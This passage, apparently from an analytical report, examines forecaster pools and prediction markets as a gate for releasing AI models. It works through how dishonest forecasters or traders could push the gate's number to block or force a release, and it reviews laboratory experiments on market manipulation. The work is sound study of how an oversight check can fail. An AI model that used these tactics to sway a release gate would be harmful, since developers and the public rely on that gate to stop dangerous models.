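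A more refined approach weights each person by how much she has improved the crowd's forecast in the past. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that this beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. But when Olsson and Loveday combined such weights with a search for the best group size, the average error was 22% higher than the whole crowd's, and results varied enormously between trials. One general explanation, from *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, is that estimating people's skills and correlations from a short record adds errors of its own.

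Evidence from forecasting sites is also mixed. The five to thirty Metaculus users with the best reputations have not clearly beaten the median of all users. But among AI forecasting bots on the same site, a team of the top ten did far better than a team of all 274 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Track records are especially slow to build for rare events. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 5%, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 10%. The better forecaster's Brier score will be lower by only 0.0025 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after around 300 resolved questions. A developer that releases a few models a year will never get that many questions from its own releases, so it would have to choose forecasters by how well they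 forecast something else.

The developer may also have too few candidates for the select-crowd method. Jack Soll, one of the researchers behind it, describes it in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, as meant for cases with perhaps 30, 40 or 100 people to choose from.

### What a dishonest member can do

A single member of a forecasting pool can manipulate its mean. If she changes her answer by d percentage points, the mean of n forecasts moves by d/n points. At low probabilities, she can move the mean much further up than down, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 3% can raise her answer by 97 points but lower it by only three.

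The table shows how this affects the release gate. When someone wants to block a release, the honest answers are evenly spaced from 0% to 6%, with a mean and median of 3%, and dishonest members answer 100%. When someone wants to force a release through, the honest answers range from 2% to 12%, with a mean and median of 7%, and dishonest members answer 0%.

| Pool and aim | Mean after one lie | Median after one lie | Liars needed with a mean | Liars needed with a median |
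|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, block | 22.4% | 4.0% | 1 | 2 |
| 50 members, block | 4.9% | 3.1% | 2 | 20 |
| 5 members, release | 5.6% | 5.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 50 members, release | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15 | 14 |

A median protects well against someone who wants to block a release. In the pool of fifty, two people can block a release if the developer uses a mean, while a median requires twenty. The median gives almost no extra protection against someone who wants to release the model, because an answer of 0% isn't much of an outlier when the honest answers are around 7%. In either direction, half the pool plus one can set the median wherever they like.

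Some aggregation methods are worse than the mean. If the developer averages log-odds, tiny probabilities become very large negative numbers. If four forecasters in a pool of five say 7% and the fifth says 0.01%, the result falls to about 2%.

Scoring forecasters on accuracy deters these lies unequally. A forecaster who believes the probability is 3% but reports 100% adds 0.94 to her expected Brier score, which is a large penalty. One who believes it is 7% but reports 0% adds only 0.005, which an employee whose bonus depends on the launch would hardly notice. Paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's forecast, as Healy and colleagues did in their poll, doesn't solve this if a member would gain more from the release than from the payment.

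Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest answers before taking the mean, has a similar strength and weakness to the median. In a pool of ten, dropping one answer from each end removes a single liar's 100%, but if two people give that answer, one of them still counts. Trimming can also remove the forecast of an honest person who knows something the others don't. In the earlier example of forecasts of 2%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 30%, it lowers the mean from 8.6% to 3.7%, which allows the model's release. That would be a serious mistake if the fifth forecaster had found a real vulnerability. A developer could instead require someone to ask for the outlier's reasons before the gate acts.

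Weighting forecasters by their track records makes the combined forecast easier to manipulate. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 7%, and the one with the best record has 40% of the weight. If she says 0%, the combined forecast falls to 4.2%. With equal weights, it would fall only to 6.3%. She could earn that weight by forecasting honestly on questions she doesn't care about, then misreport her belief on the one she does.

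### When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction

Forecasts of AI progress show that honest forecasters can share large errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that tended to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

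Some of the misses were very large. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but the score reached 94% by September.

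Todd traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. We can't be sure that other forecasters made the same mistakes, but they were looking at much the same public data.

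Adding forecasters who share the same mistaken view makes the average more precise but not more accurate. Suppose a release goes ahead if the forecast is 5% or less. The right forecast is 8%, but everyone relies on an outdated view of what the model can do, so their answers scatter around 4% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The release would then go ahead about 69% of the time if the decision used a single forecaster, about 94% of the time if it used the mean of ten, and almost always if it used the mean of a hundred.

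Adding people can also make a majority vote less accurate. The Santa Fe Institute describes research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues suggesting that groups of five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on either-or questions. For example, on a hard question that each person has a 40% chance of getting right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 51 only about 7%. On an easy question that each person has a 90% chance of getting right, a majority of five is already right 99% of the time, so a larger group can hardly improve on it.

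The usual refinements could have made the AI forecasts worse. Weighting forecasters by their geopolitical track records would have favoured the superforecasters. Trimming extreme forecasts would tend to remove people like Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Including company leaders would have helped, but a careful developer might well have left them out because they had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

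These misses are not independent, because one unexpected acceleration can make dozens of forecasts too low at once, so they don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. One prominent forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. A developer who raised every forecast to correct for past underestimates could overshoot when the trend next changed.

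A second pool would help only if its errors were different from the first pool's. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) consider two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong at once 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if their errors are fully shared. If the release gate required two pools to agree that the risk was below 5%, a second pool that used different evidence, such as reports of past incidents instead of test scores, would help the developer more than one that only had more people.

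## The argument that manipulators make markets more accurate

In July 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned prediction market on events in the Middle East. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had called it "initially a small research program", according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and trading was to begin on 1 October. The Washington Times (2003) reports that the Pentagon dropped the market less than 24 hours after Democratic members of Congress disclosed it and called it immoral.

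Most of the anger was about letting people bet on assassinations and attacks, but the critics also feared manipulation. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) records that Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan warned that terrorists might bet against their own plans "in order to mislead U.S. intelligence authorities". In *Terrorism* (2003), the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that if trading is anonymous, someone could manipulate the price, particularly if the market has few participants, and create false security or false alarm, but that if trading isn't anonymous, people who know something about terrorism will be reluctant to trade. A release market has the same problem, because anonymous accounts protect both an engineer who wants to bet on a flaw she has found and an employee who wants to push the price below 5%.

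Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, told CNN Money (2003) that it would be acceptable for the government to pay "a few tens of dollars" to learn of a terrorist threat. Stakes this small answer the worry that terrorists would get rich from the market. They are less reassuring about manipulation, because traders who can't win much have little reason to correct a false price.

### Why losing trades might help

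Hanson's bolder reply, which he developed with the economist Ryan Oprea, was that people who try to manipulate a market tend to make it more accurate. A manipulator trades to move the price, so her trades carry no information about whether the event will happen. That makes her a kind of noise trader, like people who trade on a whim or by mistake. Noise traders lose money on average to the people who trade against them. In a chapter of *Information Markets* (2006), edited by Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson writes that when other traders expect noise traders to lose more, they bet more on what they already know and put more effort into finding things out. The price should then be more accurate than if nobody had wanted to manipulate it.

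*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes the argument by building on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's simplest case, one trader knows what a contract is worth and others trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the contract's expected value given that total. If the random orders become twice as large, the informed trader can double her own, and the price will reveal exactly as much of her information as before. Her expected profit doubles, so if information costs money, she can afford more of it.

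Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator with a target price, who is worse off by the square of the distance between the actual price and that target. The other traders don't know the target. On average its level has no effect on the price, because traders who expect someone to push the price down by two points simply allow for two points. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average, since it raises the profit from being well informed. (The claim became weaker on its way to publication. The working paper by Hanson and Oprea (2004), *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, says that more uncertainty does increase accuracy, not that it can.)

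An individual attempt at manipulation can still succeed. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that if everyone else's trades are held constant, a manipulator who buys raises the price and one who sells lowers it. His claim that manipulators improve accuracy is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything the traders might know. That average is somewhat reassuring for an organisation that makes hundreds of small decisions from market prices, but a developer deciding whether to release one dangerous model has more reason to worry that manipulation will succeed in its particular case.

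The model also leaves out obstacles that matter in a thin market. Its traders are indifferent to risk, have unlimited budgets and pay no trading costs. They face a single manipulator, and they know how strongly she wants to move the price but not what price she wants.

In a different model, where traders are risk-averse, manipulators neither improve nor reduce accuracy. *Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) describes a market on the quality of online content, in which anyone can buy the same piece of information at a fixed cost. When the manipulator's aims become harder to guess, more people buy the information, until it is no longer worth its cost to anyone else. The price ends up exactly as accurate as before. Someone who relies on the price alone makes a typical error e^(ac) times that of an informed trader, where c is the cost of the information and a is the traders' aversion to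 risk. If ac is 0.1, the error is about 11% larger, whatever the manipulator's aims. In this model, a developer could make its release market more accurate by making test results cheaper to obtain, but not by attracting manipulators.

### What a manipulator expects to lose

Both models rely on the manipulator's losses to attract other traders, so it matters how large those losses are. Under Hanson's automated market maker we can calculate them. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) sets out, a trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with b ln(q/p) if the event happens. If it doesn't, she ends up with b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). One of these is a gain and the other a loss. If the price was right to begin with, so that p is the true chance, her average result is

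p × b ln(q/p) + (1 − p) × b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = −b D(p‖q)

where

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how badly the probability q describes an event whose true chance is p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so a trader who pushes a correct price in either direction loses money on average.

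The manipulator doesn't lose much, though. She spends 0.105b to push the price from 50% to 55%, but her expected loss is only about 0.005b because the contracts she buys are worth nearly what she paid. The table gives the figures for the four pushes discussed earlier, with b at 1,000.

| Price move | Outlay, the most she can lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | $105 | $5.03 |
| 90% to 95% | $693 | $20.65 |
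| 4% to 6% | $21 | $3.99 |
| 7% to 4% | $560 | $9.65 |

The employee who wants to ship the model therefore needs $560 in cash but expects to lose less than $10. For small pushes, D is close to (q − p)²/[2p(1 − p)], so halving the push cuts the expected loss to about a quarter.

The manipulator's expected loss is the expected profit of whoever reverses the push. A trader who knows that the true chance is 7%, and who finds the price at 4%, can expect to make $9.65 by moving it back. To do so, she must spend about $32 on Yes contracts that will be worthless 93% of the time. That might be enough for someone who already knows the true chance, but not for someone who would have to spend a day reading test reports to estimate it. If that research cost $1,000, b would have to be about 104,000 for the expected profit to cover it, and the employee would then need about $58,000 for her push. A developer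 that wants manipulators to attract informed traders must therefore put up a large subsidy first.

Repeated corrections raise the manipulator's costs. The blog post *Prediction market manipulation* (2010) compares her to a tenant who can rent the price but not buy it, and whose rent tends to rise as informed traders notice the error. If someone corrected the release market ten times and the employee pushed it back to 4% each time, she would have to put up another $560 per correction. After eleven pushes she would have put up about $6,200, but her expected loss would be only about $106.

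Ordinary bettors, who also lose money to better-informed traders, may matter more than manipulators. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settled No. The surplus from those bets offset what market makers lost to informed traders. This supports Hanson's idea that losing trades help sustain a market. It also suggests that a popular market can have plenty of losing trades without manipulators, while an obscure market on AI incidents may have few from any source.

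### Whether anyone will correct the price

For the argument to hold, other traders must suspect manipulation, have better information or be able to get it, have enough money to act on it, and have time to act before the decision. A release market could fail to meet any of these conditions, while a market on a national election can meet them fairly easily because polls are public, many people follow them, and an attempt to move the price in June leaves other traders months to respond.

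Traders have trouble spotting a manipulator because a manipulator's trades look much like an insider's. If the price of a contract on an incident drops from 7% to 4%, the seller may be an employee who wants the release to go ahead, or an engineer who has seen reassuring test results. Suppose another trader would put the chance of an incident at 7% if the seller knows nothing and at 4% if the seller is well informed. If she thinks the seller is at least two-thirds likely to be informed, her estimate is 5% or lower. She might buy a few contracts, but not enough to stop the release.

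Some traders may even make the error worse. *Chasing Noise* (Mendel and Shleifer, 2010) presents a model in which rational but uninformed traders occasionally mistake noise for information and follow it, so noise traders can affect prices out of proportion to their size.

Uncertainty about the manipulator can improve accuracy in Hanson and Oprea's model, but it can also cause information to be lost. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analysed a market with two traders who each trade once. The first gains something outside the market if the final price is high. When the second trader is certain of this, the first can often convince him that she is honest by making a trade that costs her money, and the final price can then reflect what both of them know. When he isn't sure whether she has an outside interest, and that interest could be large, she can't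 convince him and some information is lost.

The difference arises partly because the second trader in Chen and colleagues' model can't do his own research, so he can learn what the first trader knows only from her trade. A release market may resemble this model more than Hanson and Oprea's, because few people outside the developer will have seen the test results. The developer could help by publishing the results, or by requiring employees who trade to disclose bonuses that depend on the launch.

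Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in their chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, argue that manipulation becomes more expensive if anyone can enter the market and pay to become informed. But they add that a company may not want outsiders to see its forecasts, and that information may cost so much that new traders never offset the manipulator. In Siemroth's model of election markets, wealthy traders are among those with the strongest incentive to acquire information, presumably because they can bet more on what they learn.

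### One rich trader in a simulated market

How much money the other traders need depends on how much the manipulator has. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a much richer trader who always valued the contract about ten points too high. It varied the whale's share of the money and ran the market 100 times for each share.

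Their mathematical analysis uses nearly the same rule for the size of each trader's bet as the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz described earlier, so the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. If the other traders are right on average, then

error in the price = whale's share of the capital × error in the whale's belief.

A whale with 40% of the capital and a belief ten points too high therefore shifts the price by four points. In the simulations, a whale needed roughly that share, about 67 times the average trader's wealth, to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues read this as a sign that markets are fairly resilient. But their election started near 50%, where four points matter less than at 5%.

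By the same formula, blocking a release can take much less capital than getting one approved. A manipulator who spends all her money on No contracts trades like someone who believes the chance of an incident is zero. If everyone else believes it is 7%, she needs about 29% of the capital to bring the price down to 5%. A rival who spends all his money on Yes contracts trades like someone who is certain of an incident. If everyone else believes the chance is 4%, he needs only slightly more than 1% of the capital to raise the price above 5% and block the release.

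The error lasts longer if the other traders learn slowly. In the model, each trader's new opinion mixes her old one with fresh evidence. If the old opinion has a weight of 0.3, about 3% of an initial error remains after three rounds, compared with about 73% if the weight is 0.9. Copying the market price can also prolong the error. When a whale held 30% of the capital, moderate copying made little difference, but the price recovered more slowly and began to swing back and forth when traders based their opinions entirely on it.

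Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But Smart and colleagues fixed each trader's expertise in advance and let no new traders enter, so the extra profit couldn't pay for research or attract new traders. The simulation therefore leaves out half of the mechanism that is supposed to improve accuracy, and its market may be easier to distort than a real one with free entry. However, a deliberate manipulator might do more damage than the whale, which was merely wrong and neither tried to mislead anyone nor chose when to trade. In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could destroy the information in prices, though other experiments, which the next section describes, support Hanson.

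### Pushes that cross the threshold

A gate lets the manipulator choose when to act. If the developer reads the price at noon on an announced date, the manipulator can push it down at 11:59 and needs to hold it there only briefly. Other traders may know exactly what she is doing and have plenty of money, but still respond too late. They could leave standing offers to buy Yes below 7 cents, but they would then risk buying from someone who really did have good news about the model.

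Hanson accepts that manipulation can do harm even when it makes prices more accurate on average. His example is a market on terrorist attacks in which the attackers arrange for the largest attacks to coincide with the largest price errors. The market would then predict attacks better overall but miss the largest ones more often.

The release gate has a similar weakness even if nobody plans an incident. An employee who wants a model released has no reason to push its price from 40% to 37%, because the decision stays the same. Pushing it from 7% to 4% releases the model, and how much she would pay for that depends on what she gains from the launch (calculated in a later section). She will therefore concentrate on the models closest to the threshold. If her losses attract researchers who make the price of every other model more accurate, the market's average error could fall while the developer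 releases more models it should have held back.

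## Laboratory experiments with paid manipulators

Experimenters set the asset's value and control what each trader knows. They can pay some traders to distort the price and then measure how far it ends up from the asset's true value.

Most of these experiments give traders clues in one of two ways. In the design that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published in 1988, an asset has three possible values, say 20, 40 and 80, and each trader learns one value that is wrong. If the asset is worth 40, half the traders learn that it isn't worth 20, and the other half learn that it isn't worth 80. No trader can work out the value from one clue, but anyone with both clues could.

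Other experiments use noisy clues. The asset pays 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each of eight traders privately sees a dark or light signal that is right two-thirds of the time. Each dark signal doubles the odds that the asset pays 100, and each light one halves them. If n of the eight signals are dark, the odds are therefore

2^n / 2^(8 − n) = 4^(n − 4).

Five dark signals make the odds 4 to 1, so a market that used every clue correctly would price the asset at 80. With one dark signal, the odds are 1 to 64 and this ideal price is 1.5.

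Honest traders don't always combine their clues. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated Plott and Sunder's experiment with a larger sample and largely failed to reproduce its results. Prices did combine the clues reliably in markets where each outcome had its own contract and each contract paid every trader the same amount, as in many prediction markets. This matters for the study of manipulation because a manipulator can do little damage to prices that would contain little information anyway.

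### Half the traders paid to raise the price

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran the first laboratory test of price manipulation in an asset market, published in 2006 as *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*. They gave traders the kind of clues Plott and Sunder had used, and ran eight sessions with twelve students each. In four of the sessions, six traders received a bonus that grew with the median price, on top of their trading gains or losses. This gave them a reason to push the price up whatever the asset was worth, and the other traders knew this.

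The manipulators bid more, the other traders responded by accepting lower prices, and accuracy did not measurably change. This fits the part of Hanson and Oprea's theory in which traders adjust for manipulation they expect, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that manipulators make prices more accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report that prices in the sessions without manipulators identified the asset's value, as they had in Plott and Sunder's original experiment. Those prices therefore carried information that manipulators could destroy. Prices may not be as accurate with other groups of traders, since Corgnet and colleagues later failed to reproduce Plott and Sunder's results.

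However, with only four sessions of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The twelve people in a session react to one another, so the cautious approach is to count each session as one observation, which gives four of each kind. A conventional test on these eight observations has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 2.4 times the standard deviation between sessions. Hanson and colleagues gained some precision by using the prices within each session, but the bonus still varied only between sessions.

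### Observers who forecast from the market

The developer in the release example looks at a price and decides without trading. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added observers in a similar position. These observers had no clues and could not trade, but earned money if they predicted the asset's value correctly.

*Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, by Tila and Porter, describes an experiment in which eight traders received noisy clues and five observers watched every bid, ask and trade as it happened. In the manipulated sessions, four of the eight traders could earn up to 200 extra units if the observers predicted a target value, which was 0 in some rounds and 100 in others. The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when the target was 100 and had no effect on it when the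 target was 0.

Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. But in half of the rounds the manipulators' target was the asset's true value, so a successful push would have helped the observers. An average over all rounds can therefore hide harm in the other half, where the manipulators wanted the observers to be wrong. Those rounds are the ones comparable to an employee trying to get a dangerous model released.

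Tila and Porter then showed new students charts of the same markets, showing the completed trades but only the last bid and ask. Some students predicted alone and others in groups of three. The table gives the accuracy the researchers' regression implies when seven of the eight clues agree. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the value the clues favour.

| Who made the prediction | Without manipulators | With manipulators |
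|---|---|---|
| Individuals watching live | 83% | 76% |
| Individuals with a chart | 76% | 54% |
| Groups of three with a chart | 65% | 51% |

With manipulators in the market, the chart readers' accuracy rates of 54% and 51% were not statistically distinguishable from a coin flip. The charts came from the same trading that the live viewers had seen, so the extra loss of accuracy must come from the display or from differences between the students. The display is the more likely cause, because the manipulators had distorted bids and asks more than trades, and someone watching live could notice a high bid that attracted nobody. An automated gate that receives only a price history is in the same position as the chart readers. Giving the chart to a committee wouldn't obviously help, since the groups did worse than individuals even in markets without manipulators.

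Tila and Porter repeat the original finding that manipulators did not affect the live viewers' accuracy, but in the same regression, the coefficient behind the fall from 83% to 76% has a p-value of 0.006. That p-value may well be too small, because there were only three sessions of each kind. Still, the live viewers' forecasts look less robust than "no evidence of harm" suggests.

### A robot that buys early and sells late

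Human manipulators choose their own tactics, which makes it hard to tell exactly what an experiment has tested. Veiga and Vorsatz (2009), in *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market*, instead used a computer program that had no information about the asset's value. The program bought ten shares early in each trading period and sold them later. Three of the twelve human traders knew whether the value was high or low. When it was low, the last price of the period was significantly higher with the program than without it. Some uninformed traders had taken the early purchases as a sign that the asset was valuable and drove the price up further.

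Veiga and Vorsatz's *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008, published in a journal in 2010) reports a larger experiment, with 432 students in 36 sessions. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units, and the researchers distributed clues in three ways: four traders knew the value, all twelve had a partial clue, or only six had one. The robot significantly raised the average price in only one of the nine combinations of value and clues, when the asset was worth 125 and four traders knew it. The average price was then 303 with the robot and 234 without. By the end of the period, the prices were 237 and 213, and the difference was not statistically significant.

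One significant result in nine is weak evidence on its own. If the robot had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. But the effect appeared when a few traders knew for certain that the value was low, as it did in the earlier experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The two experiments gave different results for the last price, perhaps because the robot was a bigger part of the market in the earlier one. In that experiment, each trader started with two shares, and the robot bought ten of the 24 in the market. In the later one, each started with four, and the robot bought ten of 48. The later experiment also had four fully informed traders to resist the robot's effect on the price, up from three.

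The robot stopped trading 50 seconds before the end of each five-minute period. It imitated a speculator who inflates a price to sell at the top, whereas an employee who wants her model released needs the price to be wrong when the developer reads it. So the developer should not be much reassured that the price had mostly recovered by the end of the later experiment.

Hanson and Oprea's argument also relies on manipulators losing money. In the earlier experiment, the robot lost money on average. In the later one, it averaged between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round, depending on how the researchers distributed the clues, while a trader could secure about 1,367 by not trading. When four traders knew the value, the people who received no clue earned 1,238 units with the robot present and 1,274 without it. A manipulator with no information can apparently sometimes profit from equally uninformed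 traders.

### A push in the last ten seconds

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011), in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, tested last-minute price manipulation in a market where traders received the kind of clues Plott and Sunder used. Twelve students traded an asset worth 20, 40 or 80 units in 200-second periods. In a randomly chosen half of the periods, one of them was a manipulator, who started with the same cash and shares as the others. Instead of keeping trading profits, the manipulator earned a fixed 250 units plus 15 for every unit by which the last price exceeded the period's median price. The others knew that there might be a manipulator, but not in which periods or who it was.

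This single manipulator made prices much less accurate. In the last ten seconds, the average error was about 10 units larger than in sessions where manipulation was impossible. That increase was 13% of the asset's value if it was worth 80 and 52% if it was worth 20. Manipulators tended to sell shares in the middle of the period to raise cash, and 35% of them made more than half their purchases in the last ten seconds.

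The random choice of periods makes this evidence stronger than a comparison of different groups. When the same groups traded without a manipulator but knew there might be one, their prices were not significantly less accurate than in the sessions where manipulation was impossible.

Ordinary traders made some attempt to profit from the late buying. When manipulation was possible, they offered about 1.4 more shares at the lowest asking price in the last ten seconds, compared with an overall average of 2.7. This increase was only marginally significant and didn't stop the distortion. The traders were poor at recognising a manipulator. After each period they guessed whether one had been present, and they were right 53% of the time overall and 49% of the time when there was one.

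Suspicion of manipulation made trading more expensive. The bid-ask spread was about 20% of the midpoint where manipulation was impossible and eight to ten percentage points wider where it was possible, whether or not a manipulator was present.

In two further sessions, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš added a penalty. If at least eight of the other eleven traders guessed that a manipulator had traded, her bonus became a fine of the same size. Now 22% of the students given the opportunity to manipulate declined, and the rest bought less aggressively. Prices were no longer significantly less accurate, but the spread stayed wide. The developer could impose a similar penalty on its employees, but it would have trouble collecting one from an anonymous trader.

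### One manipulator with a third of the cash

In an experiment published in 2013, Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator. Eight traders each had 300 units of cash and a noisy clue about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market, and knew what the asset would pay.

The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid only for what observers bet on the wrong outcome. Each observer divided 100 units between the two outcomes, betting more on the one they thought likelier. The manipulator received $6.25 if observers bet an average of 50 units on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they all bet everything on it. These incentives were meant to resemble those of a terrorist who knows the target of an attack, wants the authorities to guard the wrong place, and doesn't care what the deception costs. Four students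 took turns in the role, and a manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 three-minute periods. The traders and observers knew that a manipulator might be active, but not when.

For comparison, the researchers ran a session with no manipulator. They also ran one in which the eight traders shared the larger total of 3,600 units, to check whether the extra cash alone affected prices. The correlation between the average price and the ideal price was 0.69 in the ordinary session and 0.59 in the one with extra cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so an observer could learn essentially nothing from the price about what the traders jointly knew.

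Thirty observers watched the manipulated market, and their bets bore no reliable relation to the ideal price. Among the ten who had never taken part in such an experiment, the correlation between the average bet on an outcome and whether it happened was −0.51, so they would have done better by betting the other way.

The manipulators used different methods. In the last four periods, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. Their pay didn't depend on trading profit, but they made one in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their cash in those periods. A manipulator who knows the answer can profit by trading on it at some point in the period, so she needn't lose money to the traders who might correct the price.

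### What the order book still showed

Standing bids and asks remained informative when prices did not. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks, so most offers still came from people with honest clues. Deck and colleagues measured the balance between bids and asks by subtracting the number of asks from the number of bids.

| | Asset pays nothing | Asset pays 100 |
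|---|---|---|
| Balance without a manipulator | −1.92 | +1.84 |
| Balance with a manipulator | −4.00 | −1.88 |
| Average price without a manipulator | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| Average price with a manipulator | 55.0 | 59.2 |

Even with a manipulator present, the balance differed significantly between good and bad assets, but the average price did not. The five observers who earned the most in the manipulated market responded to the balance but not significantly to the price, while the five who earned the least followed the price.

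It would be hard to build a gate on this signal, however, because the developer would have to know whether a manipulator was present. A balance of about −1.9 meant that the asset was worthless if there was no manipulator, but that it would pay 100 if there was one. Trading volume offers a hint, since there were about 26 trades per period with a manipulator and 16 without, but real news about a model would also increase trading. Anyone who learned that the gate used the order book would also have a reason to distort the bids and asks, which is mainly what the manipulators in Oprea and colleagues' experiment did.

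The evidence for the collapse in accuracy comes from only one session of each kind. The same eight people traded in all 20 periods of a session, so an unusually confused group could produce a low correlation even without a manipulator. Even if each period counts as an independent observation, a standard test of the difference between 0.59 and 0.02 gives a p-value of about 0.055. (Comparing 0.69 with 0.02 gives about 0.016, but the session with extra cash, which produced the 0.59, is the fairer comparison because the total amount of money was the same.) The experiment shows that a manipulator can ruin a market of this kind, but the size of the damage is very uncertain.

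### Why the results conflict

The manipulators in these experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Wealth | Knowledge | Pay | Visibility to others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Six of 12 traders | Partial clue | Trading profit, plus a bonus for a high median price | Others knew the direction of the push | No measurable change |
| Oprea and colleagues | Four of 8 traders | Noisy clue | Trading profit, plus a bonus if observers chose the target | Direction varied by round | No loss reported for live observers |
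| Veiga and Vorsatz, 2009 | Robot buying 10 of 24 shares | None | None; fixed program | Trades visible | Last price too high when value was low |
| Veiga and Vorsatz, 2010 | Robot buying 10 of 48 shares | None | None; fixed program | Others knew of the robot but not its program | Average price too high in one case of nine |
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | One of 12, with an equal share | Partial clue | Bonus for a high closing price only | Others knew there might be one | Large errors at the close |
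| Deck and colleagues | One trader with a third of the cash | True value | Observers' mistakes only | Others knew there might be one | Correlation near zero |

Manipulators' wealth alone doesn't explain the conflicting results. Hanson and colleagues made half the traders manipulators and found no measurable harm, while in another experiment a single manipulator with a twelfth of the starting wealth distorted the closing price. Manipulators always wanted a higher price in both experiments, so traders' knowing the direction of the manipulation isn't enough to prevent distortion either.

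Pay is a better candidate. The manipulators in Hanson and colleagues' and Oprea and colleagues' experiments bore the cost of their own trades but shared the benefit of a successful push, so each would have preferred to let the others pay for it, as Deck and colleagues point out. A lone manipulator who doesn't care about trading losses has no such reason to hold back. An employee with a launch bonus falls somewhere in between. She bears her own losses, but they would hardly restrain her, because in the earlier example she expected to lose less than $10 by pushing the release market from 7% to 4%.

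Timing probably also matters. Manipulators trying to raise a median price have to influence prices for much of the period, which gives other traders time to sell to them. A manipulator trying to raise a closing price needs to outbid the available sellers for only a few seconds. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš consider this the main reason their result differs from Hanson and colleagues' result. This is plausible, but they also changed the number of manipulators, whether trading losses counted, and whether other traders could be sure that manipulators were present. No experiment in this section varied these features one at a time.

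Manipulators didn't make prices measurably more accurate in any of these experiments, but the designs gave Hanson's mechanism little chance to work. Traders had a few minutes and couldn't buy clues beyond those they were given, and no one new could join if they noticed a mispricing. The experiments therefore test whether traders correct a manipulated price using what they already know. A release market that stayed open for weeks would give people time to investigate, but they would do so only if the possible profit justified the effort.

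The observers also faced a simpler task than a developer would, since their predictions changed nothing about the asset. (Other experiments let managers choose a policy after seeing the price, and *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports that mere suspicion of manipulation can make them disregard it, which a later section takes up.)

### Manipulation without outside pay

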